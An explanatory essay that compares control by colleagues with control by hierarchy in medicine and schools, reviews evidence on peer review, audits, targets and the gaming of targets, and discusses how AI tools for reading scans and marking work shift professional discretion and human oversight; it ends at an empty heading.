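# Control by colleagues, control by hierarchy, and professional oversight of AI in medicine and education

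## How does control by colleagues differ from control by a hierarchy?

Medicine and teaching are professions, occupations whose work is hard for outsiders to judge. A patient rarely knows whether a doctor has read a scan correctly, and few parents can tell whether an essay deserved 12 marks or 15. Someone else has to keep the work up to standard, and there are two main ways to do this. Under collegial control, formally equal experts train and review one another and make decisions together. Under hierarchical control, which sociologists also call bureaucratic control, superiors direct the work through rules, targets and supervision. Nearly every hospital and school uses both, and the balance between them determines how much discretion professionals have to decide cases by judgement instead of by rule. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read scans, suggest diagnoses, mark tests and tutor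 pupils are now entering workplaces where that balance was already in dispute.

A radiologist might report a small spot on a patient's lung as an old scar, while the chest physician who ordered the scan suspects early cancer. If colleagues settle the matter, the physician brings the images to a weekly meeting where radiologists, surgeons, cancer specialists and pathologists discuss difficult cases. Someone asks for the scan from four years ago, and the surgeon points out that a needle could not easily reach the spot. Without anyone giving an order, the group agrees after ten minutes to repeat the scan in three months, and the radiologist amends the report.

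In a hierarchy, the physician instead sends a written query to the head of radiology, who finds that the hospital's guideline calls for a repeat scan for a spot of this size and instructs the radiologist to change the report. A physician who still objects can appeal to the medical director, whose decision is final. The file records who decided and under which rule.

The patient gets a repeat scan either way, but the meeting's decision is valid because the people competent to judge the case agreed on it, while the head of radiology's is valid because that person held the right post and applied the right rule. The likely mistakes also differ: a group can agree on a mistake for which no single member is accountable, while a head of department can faithfully apply a guideline to a patient its writers never considered.

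### Weber on offices and committees

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of both arrangements. In a bureaucracy, according to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922), people obey impersonal rules rather than a person, so a command is binding only within the powers those rules give the office. Each office has its own tasks, and a higher office supervises each lower one. Grievances and appeals go up the same hierarchy. Officials get their posts through technical qualifications, usually an examination or a diploma. They receive a fixed salary, depend on their superiors' judgement for promotion, and put their decisions in writing. Weber's examples of bureaucracy included private clinics, endowed hospitals and the hospitals of religious orders.

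Weber thought hierarchy rested on knowledge, and called bureaucratic administration "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". He considered it more precise, stable and reliable than any other form of administration, which let the people at the top predict results. But he saw a difficulty at the top, because the head is often not a specialist. He observed that a trained permanent official will usually get his way in the long run against the minister who is nominally in charge. A hospital chief executive facing a department of neurosurgeons is in much the same position as the minister.

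Weber used the word "collegiality" more widely than later writers on the professions. Some of his examples were ways of blocking power, such as the Roman consuls' right to veto each other. Others were groups that had to consult and vote before an act was valid, or bodies that only gave advice. The lung meeting is often advisory, since the treating doctor commonly keeps the final decision. Weber expected advisory bodies to survive even where collegial bodies had lost the power to act.

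Weber credited collegial bodies with weighing decisions more thoroughly. They could also promote objectivity and integrity by limiting the power of individuals, and they gave different specialists a place to reconcile their views. But he thought they were slower, made policy less consistent and, above all, obscured responsibility, which in larger bodies "disappears almost entirely", whereas under a single head everyone knows who must answer. He concluded that the need for quick, unambiguous decisions was driving collegial bodies out, and pointed to Prussia, where a single district president had replaced the old collegial governments. He also did not think collegiality was democratic, since privileged groups had often used it to maintain strict equality among themselves while excluding everyone else.

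Much of this evidence came from states and ruling councils, and it applies only partly to professional work. Delay that would cripple a foreign ministry may do little harm when six people spend ten minutes on one patient's lung. The problem of lost responsibility applies more fully, because a patient harmed by a committee's advice still needs to know who answers for it. Sahlin and Eriksson-Zetterquist (2023) report in *University Collegiality and the Erosion of Faculty Authority* that the sociologist Malcolm Waters made a broader criticism in 1989. He argued that Weber had treated collegiality almost entirely in negative terms and had left out the arrangements that professional groups build for themselves.

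### Waters's six features

Waters tried to correct the omission by listing six features of a collegial organisation, drawing on Weber and the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Sahlin and Eriksson-Zetterquist apply the list to universities, but each feature has a counterpart in hospitals and schools.

Control by colleagues starts from specialised theoretical knowledge, by which Waters meant complex knowledge that nobody can reduce to a routine and that goes out of date unless its holders keep it up. Authority then follows expertise. A hospital's finance director cannot check a children's heart specialist's reading of a newborn's heart ultrasound, and a skin specialist is hardly more able to do so.

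The people who hold such knowledge are members of a profession. They begin as apprentices, and commitment to a vocation ties them to good work more than their contracts do. A junior doctor works beside senior doctors for years, learning how to examine an abdomen and when to wake the consultant at night. A trainee teacher observes other teachers' lessons before taking a class alone.

Formal equality means that no field of expertise ranks below another. The surgeon at the lung meeting cannot overrule the pathologist on what the cells show, and a head of physics has no authority to correct a colleague's marking of a French oral. Formal equality also has a practical basis, according to Waters, because specialists do such different work that their performance is hard to compare. Large differences in prestige remain, however, because members compete for resources and talented recruits.

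An autonomous group polices itself, and its members set standards among themselves, mostly without formal rules. Waters, quoted in *Revitalizing Collegiality* (Eriksson-Zetterquist and Sahlin, 2023), added that breaches of professional ethics are also for the group alone to handle unless somebody has broken the law. For example, surgeons in a department might decide among themselves when a new colleague can operate unsupervised, and history teachers might choose how to teach the causes of a war.

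Scrutiny of product follows from equality and autonomy, because experts who have no boss to inspect their work must let their colleagues inspect it. Hospital doctors hold conferences on deaths and complications, and in many European breast-screening programmes a second radiologist reads every mammogram. Teachers swap samples of marked essays to check whether they would give the same marks. How much bad work such scrutiny catches is an empirical question.

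The last feature is that members decide collectively. Since no specialist sees the whole problem, a decision is legitimate only when all members have taken part and can support it. They aim for consensus and use votes mainly to protect minorities. In German schools, for example, the teachers of a class meet at the end of the year to decide whether a struggling pupil moves up to the next grade.

Few real groups have all six features at full strength. In *Collegiality as political work*, Denis, Veronesi and colleagues (2019) argue that professionals must continually win collegiality inside the organisations that employ them, partly by resisting managers and partly by working out new arrangements with them. They criticise Waters for treating it as something professions possess by nature. They also warn that a norm of collegiality can be used to discipline awkward colleagues or shut people out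 of an elite. On their account, a hospital full of experts may have very little collegial control, so an observer has to look at who decides what.

Eriksson-Zetterquist and Sahlin want to restore collegiality in universities, but they concede that it can bring slow decisions, quarrels, narrow-mindedness and the favouring of people who resemble existing members. They partly defend the slowness. Company executives may deliberate for months behind closed doors and then announce the result in a day, while colleagues argue in the open, so the difference in speed looks bigger than it is. The charge of narrow-mindedness seems harder to answer, because a group that chooses its own members and standards may never hear the objection it most needs. A manager can set two teams to work on rival methods, but a group of like-minded experts may need an outsider to insist on it.

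### Who is in command?

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson added customers to colleagues and managers as a third group that could control work. Consumers are in command in a free market, managers are in command in a bureaucracy, and specialised workers control their own work under professionalism. In *Professionalism*, Freidson (2001) called this last arrangement the third logic, and held that each of the three needs its own kind of knowledge, career, education and ideology. In the case of the lung scan, a patient under the market logic buys a scan from whichever clinic advertises best. Under the bureaucratic logic, a manager decides which patients qualify. Under the professional logic, a doctor makes that choice, and other doctors judge whether it was sound.

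Freidson's earlier article, *Theory and the Professions* (1989), defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. Crafts such as carpentry have also had this control, and their work also requires discretion. Professions differ in requiring abstract knowledge, which members learn in a school from teachers who belong to the profession. Those teachers have time for research, so a profession can produce its own innovations, while a craft must keep defending itself against substitutes that outsiders invent. Members must also be able to make a living from their training, so they need a nearly exclusive right to do the work. According to *Managing Professional Work*, the state grants this right in medicine by licensing physicians and forbidding everyone else to practise. For full control, law or custom must also allow only members to supervise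 and evaluate the work.

Collegial control is in a sense a bargain that the public can reopen. Freidson argued that an occupation has no power of its own beyond its knowledge and skill, so it has to persuade the state that a monopoly will serve the public. Its leaders therefore promise to select members carefully, train them in ethics and discipline the incompetent. Performance rarely if ever matches those promises, he wrote, and a wide enough gap weakens the profession's case for being left alone.

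### Routine work, non-routine work and the mixture

Employers accept collegial control because some types of task need it, the French sociologist Emmanuel Lazega argues in *Bureaucracy, Collegiality and Social Change* (2020). Bureaucracy suits routine work, which people can co-ordinate through hierarchy and impersonal dealings, but non-routine work needs peers who deliberate, sit on committees and know one another personally. When a task is new or unusual, there are many possible standards of good work, and no superior can write the instruction in advance or check the result against it. People who understand the problem have to argue it out. To do so, they rely on what Lazega calls relational infrastructures, the stable patterns of who seeks advice from whom and whose opinions have influence.

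Colleagues can control each other without liking each other. Lazega's earlier book, *Collegial Phenomenon*, is a network study of an American corporate law firm. It portrays the partners as independent entrepreneurs who compete for status while bound by a demanding partnership agreement. Eriksson-Zetterquist and Sahlin cite his comparison of bureaucratic meetings, where people report upwards and receive instructions, with collegial ones, where they take turns, joke, lose their tempers and fight openly.

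The link between non-routine work and collegiality is looser than Lazega's two types suggest. Scholars of bureaucracy have replied that large firms do innovative work within a hierarchy by setting up special divisions with enough autonomy for it. A single job can also include both routine and non-routine work. A radiologist may read dozens of unremarkable chest X-rays in a morning and then, from the same queue, one that requires consulting three colleagues and a textbook.

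That is one reason why hospitals and schools mix the two kinds of control. Drug storage, billing and staff rotas run on rules, and few doctors would want a committee to deliberate on each of them, but doctors take puzzling cases to colleagues. A school keeps attendance registers and fire drills under the head's authority, while teachers settle among themselves what counts as a good argument in an essay. Lazega speaks of "collegial pockets" inside larger bureaucracies. In Davis's review, *Emmanuel Lazega, Bureaucracy, Collegiality, and Social Change*, bureaucracy is the dominant side of modern organisations. The pockets are never quite secure, because managers depend on them for creative work, but autonomous people who trust one another can also resist. On Carrigan's (2018) reading in *The social struggle between collegiality and bureaucracy*, the surrounding organisation therefore tends to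 keep them small.

Sahlin and Eriksson-Zetterquist distinguish vertical from horizontal collegiality, which helps in judging how much collegial control a workplace has left. Vertical collegiality consists of formal powers: seats on boards and committees, votes on appointments and budgets, and a leader whom colleagues elect as first among equals. Horizontal collegiality consists of peers reviewing, criticising and advising one another, often across institutions. It does not mean friendliness. The two depend on each other, because a committee of experts has little authority unless the wider community of experts respects it, and it relies partly on peers' reviews when deciding appointments and promotions. But Sahlin and Eriksson-Zetterquist report that in universities, formal faculty powers have weakened while peer review in journals and research councils has held up somewhat better. The same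 could happen in a hospital, where doctors might telephone each other for second opinions every day and still have no vote on what equipment the hospital buys or how many patients each of them must see.

### Why teachers have less of it than doctors

Freidson's conditions also show how much doctors and teachers differ. Doctors teach in the medical schools, and specialist bodies run by doctors set many of the later examinations. Even inside a large organisation, the person giving a doctor orders is often another doctor. According to *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, Freidson emphasised this in the 1980s, arguing that where individual physicians had become subordinates, other physicians would be managing them or shaping their management. His opponents thought that rebellious consumers, capitalist employers or large corporations were eroding the profession's position. Insurers'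 refusals to pay for treatments lend their view some support, although doctors started from a strong position.

Teachers have less control over their profession than doctors do. They usually hold a licence, and most head teachers once taught, but in many countries the government decides what pupils must learn, an outside body sets and marks the important examinations, and inspectors grade the school. Teachers also have a weaker exclusive right to do their work. Schools short of staff let unqualified adults teach, and many countries let parents teach their children at home, whereas hospitals short of surgeons do not let unqualified people operate. A 1969 collection edited by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni grouped teachers with nurses and social workers as "semi-professions". The label is condescending, but it reflects a real difference in control.

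Who pays may partly explain the difference. Freidson argued that professionals have power when their clients are many, scattered and individually weak, and lose it when clients are few and well organised. He cited a study of Chicago lawyers by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, which found that lawyers in prestigious firms serving corporations had less power over their clients than lower-status lawyers serving neighbourhood shops and families. By the same reasoning, teachers in a state school system should have less power because they face one very large client. They also have a harder time persuading the public that their knowledge is beyond a layperson's grasp, since almost every voter has spent a decade watching teachers work. Colleagues can inspect the scans and case notes that doctors keep on file, but a lesson happens behind a closed door and leaves no comparable record.

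The difference between control by colleagues and control by a hierarchy varies by country, and statute can change it. In 2012 Scotland made its General Teaching Council independent of government, while England abolished its own council and gave the regulation of teachers to a government agency. So when a school introduces a new marking system, teachers in one country may have a professional body of their own to take it up with, while those in another may just be told to use it.

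### Human oversight and three uses of AI

Lazega expected digital technology to strengthen bureaucratic control. In his account, platforms recast personal relations among colleagues in impersonal terms and reduce collegial processes to parameters, which helps to neutralise the solidarity that made collegial pockets hard to control. He was worried about data on how people work together. An AI system that reads scans or marks essays is more directly involved in the work, because it produces the judgements that professionals claimed the discretion to make.

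The usual safeguard is human oversight, the ability of people to understand, check, overrule and stop an automated system. Oversight is incomplete if a doctor may reject a system's output but cannot tell when it is wrong, or if a teacher spots a faulty mark but cannot change it. A reviewer is the professional who checks an output, before or after it takes effect, and an override is a decision to reject it. What a reviewer can do depends heavily on which of three jobs the system has.

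| Use | What the system does | What the professional does | In a hospital | In a school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Offers a finding or suggestion | Makes the decision and may ignore the advice | Software circles a possible tumour; the radiologist writes the report | A program suggests a mark; the teacher reads the essay and sets the grade |
| Drafting for approval | Produces the complete decision or document | Approves, edits or rejects it | Software writes the scan report; the radiologist signs it | A program writes marks and comments; the teacher releases them |
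| Acting autonomously | Produces an output that takes effect at once | Checks samples, complaints or overall results, if anything | Software screens eye photographs for diabetic damage and refers patients itself | A tutoring program marks an exercise and picks the next one |

The borders between advice, drafts and autonomous action are less firm in practice than in a table. A radiologist with a hundred scans to read before evening may treat the system's advice as a draft. A teacher who approves thirty sets of comments in five minutes has in effect let the system act autonomously. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output or the absence of a warning without enough checking, makes both shifts more likely.

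Either colleagues or a hierarchy can control each use of AI. A hospital might require radiologists to justify every override to a manager, which would discourage them from disagreeing with the software. Or it might have them bring their overrides to a weekly meeting, where colleagues could find out whether the software or the radiologist had been right. With an autonomous system, no professional approves individual cases, and control passes to whoever chooses the system, sets its thresholds and decides when to switch it off. Those people may be a committee of doctors or teachers, an administrator, or the company that sold the software.

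## How well do colleagues control one another's work?

Doctors and teachers missed each other's mistakes long before software read scans or marked essays, so it would be unfair to hold people who check AI systems to a standard that no human reviewer has met. It would also be careless to assume that a check works because a qualified person does it. A sensible baseline for judging these checks is how often colleagues notice bad work and what they then do about it.

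### From the licence to the quiet word

Much of the control comes early in a career. In Education Evolving's *Professional control*, George Isham, chief health officer of the American health-care organisation HealthPartners, described the sequence for doctors as university training, an internship and residency in a specialty, admission by that specialty's board, and a state licence. But these checks become less informative over time. A surgeon who qualified at 32 may at 60 be using techniques that no examiner has watched them perform, and Britain did not require doctors to renew their licences every five years until 2012.

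Doctors can ask for a second opinion, but someone must first feel unsure enough to ask, and the second doctor usually knows what the first one thinks. Double reading of scans and double marking of scripts avoid both problems, provided the two people work separately. Each judges every case, however easy it looks, and a third person can settle disagreements. If the second marker can see the first mark, the second marking is closer to approving that mark than to judging the script independently. Separate judgement takes twice the expert hours, which limits its use. Case conferences involve more colleagues, but they cover only the cases that somebody puts on the list.

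Peer review can also be partly hierarchical. *Bureaucratic authority in the “company of equals”* (Boyd, 1998) analysed recordings of telephone reviews of treatment decisions, in which a doctor questions a fellow doctor with the authority of an organisation.

A good deal of checking leaves no record. For *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, Tarrant, Leslie and colleagues (2017) spent about 910 hours observing 19 English intensive care units and interviewed 98 staff. When a doctor was about to use a port on a patient's line without wiping it, a nurse offered to fetch a wipe. Someone asked a consultant whether the adrenaline should be on; it was off, and the consultant admitted the oversight. An anaesthetist said "Stop" to a trainee who had just pierced an artery. After a lapse, colleagues responded with jokes, a private "quiet word" or, at worst, a brutal telling-off.

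Tarrant and colleagues judged that these interventions generally kept practice safe, though not consistently. Senior staff could easily dismiss a polite hint. In one unit, a nurse offered a gown to a consultant who had come to the patient's head during a line insertion. The consultant said no four times, and the nurse left the gown on the trolley. Colleagues also sometimes enforced local habits that had little to do with safety. The units were taking part in a national programme to reduce infections, which encouraged staff to challenge poor practice, so other wards may do worse.

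### Colleagues who should not be practising

Speaking privately to a colleague about poor work helps only if the colleague listens. Freidson spent years studying what doctors do when one of them doesn't. His evidence came from an eighteen-month field study of 55 salaried doctors in an American medical group, described in *Prepaid Group Practice and the New “Demanding Patient”* (1973). The study involved attending all the staff meetings, examining files, listening to lunchtime talk and interviewing every doctor. The group had few written rules, and the ones its administrators enforced concerned pay and hours, which left the quality of care largely to colleagues.

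In *Doctoring Together* (1975), Freidson reported that the doctors in one medical group dealt cautiously with one another's mistakes. They excused "normal" mistakes, the kind any competent doctor might make, and were reluctant to judge a case they had not seen. An earlier article by Freidson and Buford Rhea had described the usual penalty as a "talking to". Tarrant and colleagues point out that such penalties depend on doctors having absorbed the group's norms and caring about its disapproval. Respect for a colleague's autonomy may also keep people from speaking up. Freidson closely observed a single group half a century ago, and we cannot tell from a study of that kind how common the problem is.

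A national survey of American doctors in seven specialties gives a rough idea of how well they control one another's work. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports that 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible doctors replied, and that 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. In the previous three years, 309 of the respondents, or 17%, had known of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice, and two-thirds of these had reported the most recent one. Of the 309, 19% said they had at some time kept quiet because they thought someone else was dealing with the problem, 15% because they thought nothing would come of a report, and 12% because they feared retribution.

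Among doctors who knew of a problem colleague, 76% of those in hospitals reported the colleague, against 44% of those in practices of one or two doctors. Doctors in these small practices may have had nobody obvious to tell, or may have relied on the colleague for holiday cover. Either way, reporting was more common where there was a hierarchy to report to, which suggests that control by colleagues depends on control by hierarchy more than its defenders tend to admit.

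DesRoches told Scientific American, in *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues*, that the findings "cast serious doubt on the ability of medicine to self-regulate" where such doctors are concerned. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, was more cautious, because incompetence is often not clear-cut and a doctor who hesitates may be unsure about the case. The fact that a third did not report a colleague also does not mean that a third of bad doctors escape action. Several respondents may have known the same colleague, and some of those who thought someone else was handling the problem were presumably right. But the survey also missed any poor doctor whom no colleague had recognised as one.

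### Bristol

Concerns about children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, in the west of England, first arose in 1986 or 1987, and from 1988 they surfaced inside the hospital. The hospital formally stopped the operations in 1995. A public inquiry then took written evidence from 577 witnesses, 238 of them parents, and collected the medical records of more than 1,800 children. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) estimated that between 30 and 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery from 1991 to 1995 than would have died in a typical English unit. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate was roughly double that elsewhere, and differences in the mix of patients did not explain the gap.

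The clinicians recorded deaths, met to discuss results, sent annual returns to a national register and got national figures back. By 1990 at the latest, they had data showing that they were doing worse than other centres. But they expected to improve with practice and were reassured by the 1990 figures, which turned out to be an exception. The anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin wrote to the chief executive that year and later took his own data to one colleague after another. Nobody told him he was wrong to do this, but they advised him to verify the figures and talk to colleagues, including those whose work worried him.

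The inquiry described a "club culture" that left too much control with a few people. James Wisheart, one of the surgeons, was also the medical director, so a colleague who took concerns up the hierarchy might have had to raise them with him.

Bristol was a failure of hierarchy as well as a case of doctors shielding doctors. The chief executive had made it known that staff should not bring him problems to solve. The national advisory group for specialised services thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring quality, while the Royal College thought the advisory group or the hospital was. In July 1994 an official at the Department of Health missed a chance to look more closely at the deaths. The inquiry therefore wanted changes on both sides: compulsory appraisal and revalidation for doctors, published standards of care, and independent outside monitoring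 of results.

### Feedback from people who know the work

Bristol had plenty of data, but nobody had to act on it. Audit and feedback is meant to fix that problem. Someone measures what a health professional does, compares it with a standard and shows that person the result. *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review by Cochrane, an international network that pools medical research, covers 292 randomised trials, most of them about doctors. The median gain in the desired practice, compared with control groups, was 2.7 percentage points, and about a quarter of the results showed no gain or a decline. The pooled average, which gives more weight to larger trials, was 6.2 points. With a gain of that size, if 60 patients in 100 were getting the right prescription before, about 66 would get it afterwards.

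Feedback had larger effects when a local champion whom the recipient already knew took part, when it described the individual instead of the team, and when it compared the recipient with top performers. Comparison with the average colleague made no clear difference. These results are consistent with the idea that a respected peer has an influence that a printout lacks. But the trials may have differed in other ways, and most of them combined feedback with something else, usually teaching. Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects.

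Teachers get less information of this kind, since colleagues seldom see them teach. In 2000 Cincinnati's public schools introduced an evaluation that each teacher typically went through every five years. A high-performing teacher from outside the school watched three lessons, and the principal or another administrator watched a fourth. They scored dozens of skills against written descriptions. For example, a teacher who routinely asked thought-provoking questions and followed them up was rated "distinguished" at questioning, while one who answered his own questions was rated "unsatisfactory". The evaluators gave written comments after every visit and met the teacher at least once.

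*The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance* (Taylor and Tyler, 2012) compares the pupils of 105 mid-career maths teachers in grades four to eight before and after each teacher was evaluated. The district had scheduled most first evaluations years ahead, based on when it hired each teacher, so schools were less likely to have picked a convenient moment. In the years after the evaluation, pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The weakest teachers improved most. During the evaluation year, the gain was only half as large and not statistically significant, so the improvement was not just a matter of teachers performing better while observed.

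Reading scores did not rise, however, and the maths gain was clear only among teachers who taught no other subject. More than 90% of teachers received one of the top two overall grades, although the evaluators were much less lenient about particular lessons and skills. Colleagues seem willing to record that a teacher's questioning is poor and still give that teacher a high overall grade. The evaluations also combined peers, the principal and a scoring guide, so the study cannot isolate the peers' contribution. Taylor and Tyler, quoted in the Acton Institute's *Cincinnati’s Promising Teacher Evaluation Method*, put the direct cost at about $7,500 per teacher evaluated, nearly all of it for evaluators' salaries. The evaluators were also good teachers, and someone else had to take their classes.

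### Targets and bonuses

Managers can set a target or pay for results, which costs less than sending someone to watch a lesson. Britain tried this on a large scale in 2004, when a new contract tied roughly a quarter of a family practice's income to some 146 indicators, such as whether patients with diabetes had their blood pressure under control. Stephen Campbell and colleagues tracked 42 English practices and reported in 2009 that care for asthma and diabetes, which was already improving, at first improved faster. By 2007 improvement had slowed, and for asthma and heart disease the parts of care that earned no payment had got worse. Practices could also exclude unsuitable patients from the count, which was sensible for a frail 90-year-old but gave practices just short of a threshold a reason to exclude patients who should have been counted.

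English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from about 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the middle of 2004, but departures clustered in the last minutes before the limit. In a 2006 paper on gaming in the English health service, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described patients waiting in ambulances outside because the four hours began only when they entered the hospital. Some family practices with a target of seeing patients within 48 hours stopped taking bookings further ahead than that.

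In schools the results look weaker. Taylor and Tyler described the early research on merit pay as mixed. In a three-year experiment in Nashville, maths teachers could earn bonuses of up to $15,000 if their pupils' scores rose enough, but overall their pupils did no better than those of teachers who weren't offered bonuses. High-stakes tests also gave school staff a reason to cheat. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators in Chicago did so in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

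Still, the four-hour target changed waiting times much more than audit and feedback usually changes prescribing. Targets seem to work better when the measure captures most of what people want, as waiting time nearly does, than when it captures only a small part, as a maths score does. Peers can judge more of what the measure misses, though their reviews cost money. It may also be hard to use one inspection both to reward or punish staff and to help them learn. Taylor and Tyler cite the view that staff who face rewards and punishments come to see evaluation as punitive, which makes it less useful for learning. In Cincinnati, the stakes for experienced teachers were low.

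### Do professions protect their own?

Some critics attribute the failures of peer control to the way professions work. A profession that has persuaded the state to let it judge its own members has an interest in all of them looking competent. *Rethinking collegiality* (McDonald, Checkland and colleagues, 2009) summarises Freidson's view that collegiality teaches doctors to be loyal to one another and presents them all to outsiders as competent. A doctor who reports a colleague breaks that loyalty and makes it harder to present all doctors as competent.

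Doctors also have a financial interest in controlling their own profession. According to *The Position of the Soviet Physician*, an autonomous medical profession can claim that its work is too complex for outsiders to judge its members' misdeeds, and it often controls how many students enter medical school. Admitting fewer students reduces competition for doctors already in practice. *Theories at the Crossroads* recounts the sociologist Julius Roth's 1974 argument that many of the traits scholars list as marks of a profession are unproven claims to control and autonomy. According to *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, Freidson had by 1985 narrowed his charge of "professional dominance" mainly to doctors' licensing power and their control over subordinate health workers.

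Self-protection would explain why colleagues went unreported and why action at Bristol was delayed for years, but so would doubtful cases, misplaced optimism and confusion about whose job it was to act. The BRI Inquiry said the Bristol staff were dedicated people who had not wilfully harmed anyone. But it still recommended that standards of care should not come from "individual professional groups talking to themselves".

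Denis and colleagues answer the critics. If professionals have to achieve collegiality, a bad version of it is a failure they can correct, and they may do so while resisting their managers. In one English hospital, doctors refused to file incident reports because they saw the system as the managers' project, yet some of them adapted their departments' own methods of handling clinical risk to the new safety agenda. English heart surgeons quietly resisted publishing their results, while other surgeons, at national level, took charge of publication to keep managers from controlling it. The American Medical Association agreed with Congress to produce more than 100 standard measures of doctors' performance. Denis and colleagues call this kind of participation co-production.

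Professions can evidently accept more scrutiny than their harshest critics think. But in these cases managers or governments were already pressing for it, and Denis and colleagues examine who governs the work, not whether patients fared better. The surgeons also strengthened their position by taking charge of the figures, much as a critic would have predicted. Denis and colleagues see a risk that only a minority of professionals will help write the new standards, working as equals. Other surgeons and teachers would then receive those standards much like instructions from a manager.

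## What happens to professional control when a tool makes the judgement?

A written standard still needs someone to apply it. A doctor who thinks a guideline doesn't suit a patient can usually depart from it and explain why in the notes, and a teacher can read a marking scheme generously. Software can apply the standard itself, so other people have made many of the choices before the doctor or teacher sees the case.

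### Where the choices go

When a hospital buys a system that scores chest scans for the likelihood of cancer, the developers have already chosen the data it learned from and the target it predicts, and that target may differ from what doctors care about. For example, American health systems used an algorithm to identify patients who needed extra care, but it predicted patients' costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, because less was spent on their care. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the bias.

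Someone also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. If ten patients in a thousand have cancer, a low threshold might flag 200 scans and catch nine of the ten, while a high one might flag 50 and catch seven. The hospital must decide whether catching two more cancers is worth 148 more false alarms. Doctors at a lung meeting weigh that kind of question for each patient, but a vendor can decide it for all of them by setting a default threshold.

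The hospital next decides where in the process to use the score. If radiologists see it after drafting their own report, it works like a second opinion. If they see it first, it gives them a starting point. The hospital could also use the scores only to sort the queue, in which case they would affect how long each patient waits even if no radiologist saw the scores.

Radiologists also need time to use their right to overrule the software. A radiologist who reads 100 scans in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each. If managers justified buying the software by promising 200 scans a day, that falls to 2.4 minutes, and the right to overrule becomes less useful.

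The software can log every override. A manager might see that one radiologist rejects 12% of the alerts and another 3%, and will probably ask the first to explain, although the second may be letting the software's mistakes through. Radiologists still sign every report and formally keep all their authority, but Weber's non-specialist chief, who could never judge the experts' work, now has an override rate for each of them.

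### From the street to the system

Dutch civil servants went through a similar change over about thirty years. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces it in the office that awarded student grants. The office began as what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called a street-level bureaucracy, in which public employees deal directly with citizens and have a lot of discretion. Officials knew many of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They could decide that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for a degree.

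Computers came into use in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because a printed decision needed fixed categories and those categories needed a fixed list of facts. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer made the decision, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected.

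By the end of the 1990s students were entering their own data, the office was using income figures from the tax authorities, and the clerks were disappearing. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage production, or answer questions and objections. Speeding fines were also automated. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990 a camera recorded the speed, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

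The discretion moved to the people who turned the law into code. They had to define vague terms and decide how the rules connected. An administrative court later rejected their translation of the rules on students' travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis did not want the old officials back, because a computer cannot be swayed by seeing who came by car, and they cited research in similar agencies which found that expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions. But they worried that nobody was holding the designers to account. *Digital discretion*, a review of later research, similarly suggests that automation may strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

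Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large "decision-making factories" and left open whether teaching or nursing would follow. They thought automation came most easily where the law took an if-then form, the cases were numerous and alike, and one central organisation handled them. Diagnosis and essay marking seldom fit if-then rules, which gave doctors and teachers some protection from automation in 2002. Machine learning has weakened that protection, because developers can now train a system on thousands of past judgements without writing down the rules behind them.

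### A closed tool among colleagues

When a department buys a closed commercial system, whose workings the vendor keeps secret, several of Waters's features of collegial control become harder to maintain, peer scrutiny most of all. At the lung meeting, the surgeon can ask the radiologist why a spot looks like a scar. In *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) describe how an accountant who uses software to search a company's books for suspicious transactions can see which ones it flagged, but not why it flagged them or which others it nearly flagged. A radiologist has the same difficulty with a spot that scored just below the threshold.

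Colleagues can check an AI system's results without seeing its code. They can run it on several hundred of their own old scans, where they know which patients turned out to have cancer, and count its mistakes. This local validation takes time and needs the vendor's co-operation, but it is a form of peer scrutiny, and many departments have never tested their own members so systematically.

Doctors' autonomy depends more on whether the contract lets them change the tool's threshold than on whether they can see its code. An autonomous group sets its own standards, and the threshold is one of them. If the department can adjust it and see the effect, the doctors keep much of their control even though the algorithm stays secret. If only the vendor can adjust it, the vendor in effect decides how many missed cancers the department accepts.

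The doctors might also vote to buy the system but have no say when an update changes it a year later. Collective decisions are valuable partly because members notice different things, and six specialists who have all read the same output before meeting may bring fewer independent opinions. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) raise a related concern that widespread use of AI in government offices could reduce the variety of moral outlooks that lets officials correct one another. But they deny that AI necessarily removes responsibility. Where it does, they blame design decisions by the developer and the institution, and they want the people who work with a system to be able to verify that it works properly.

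### Houston's teacher scores

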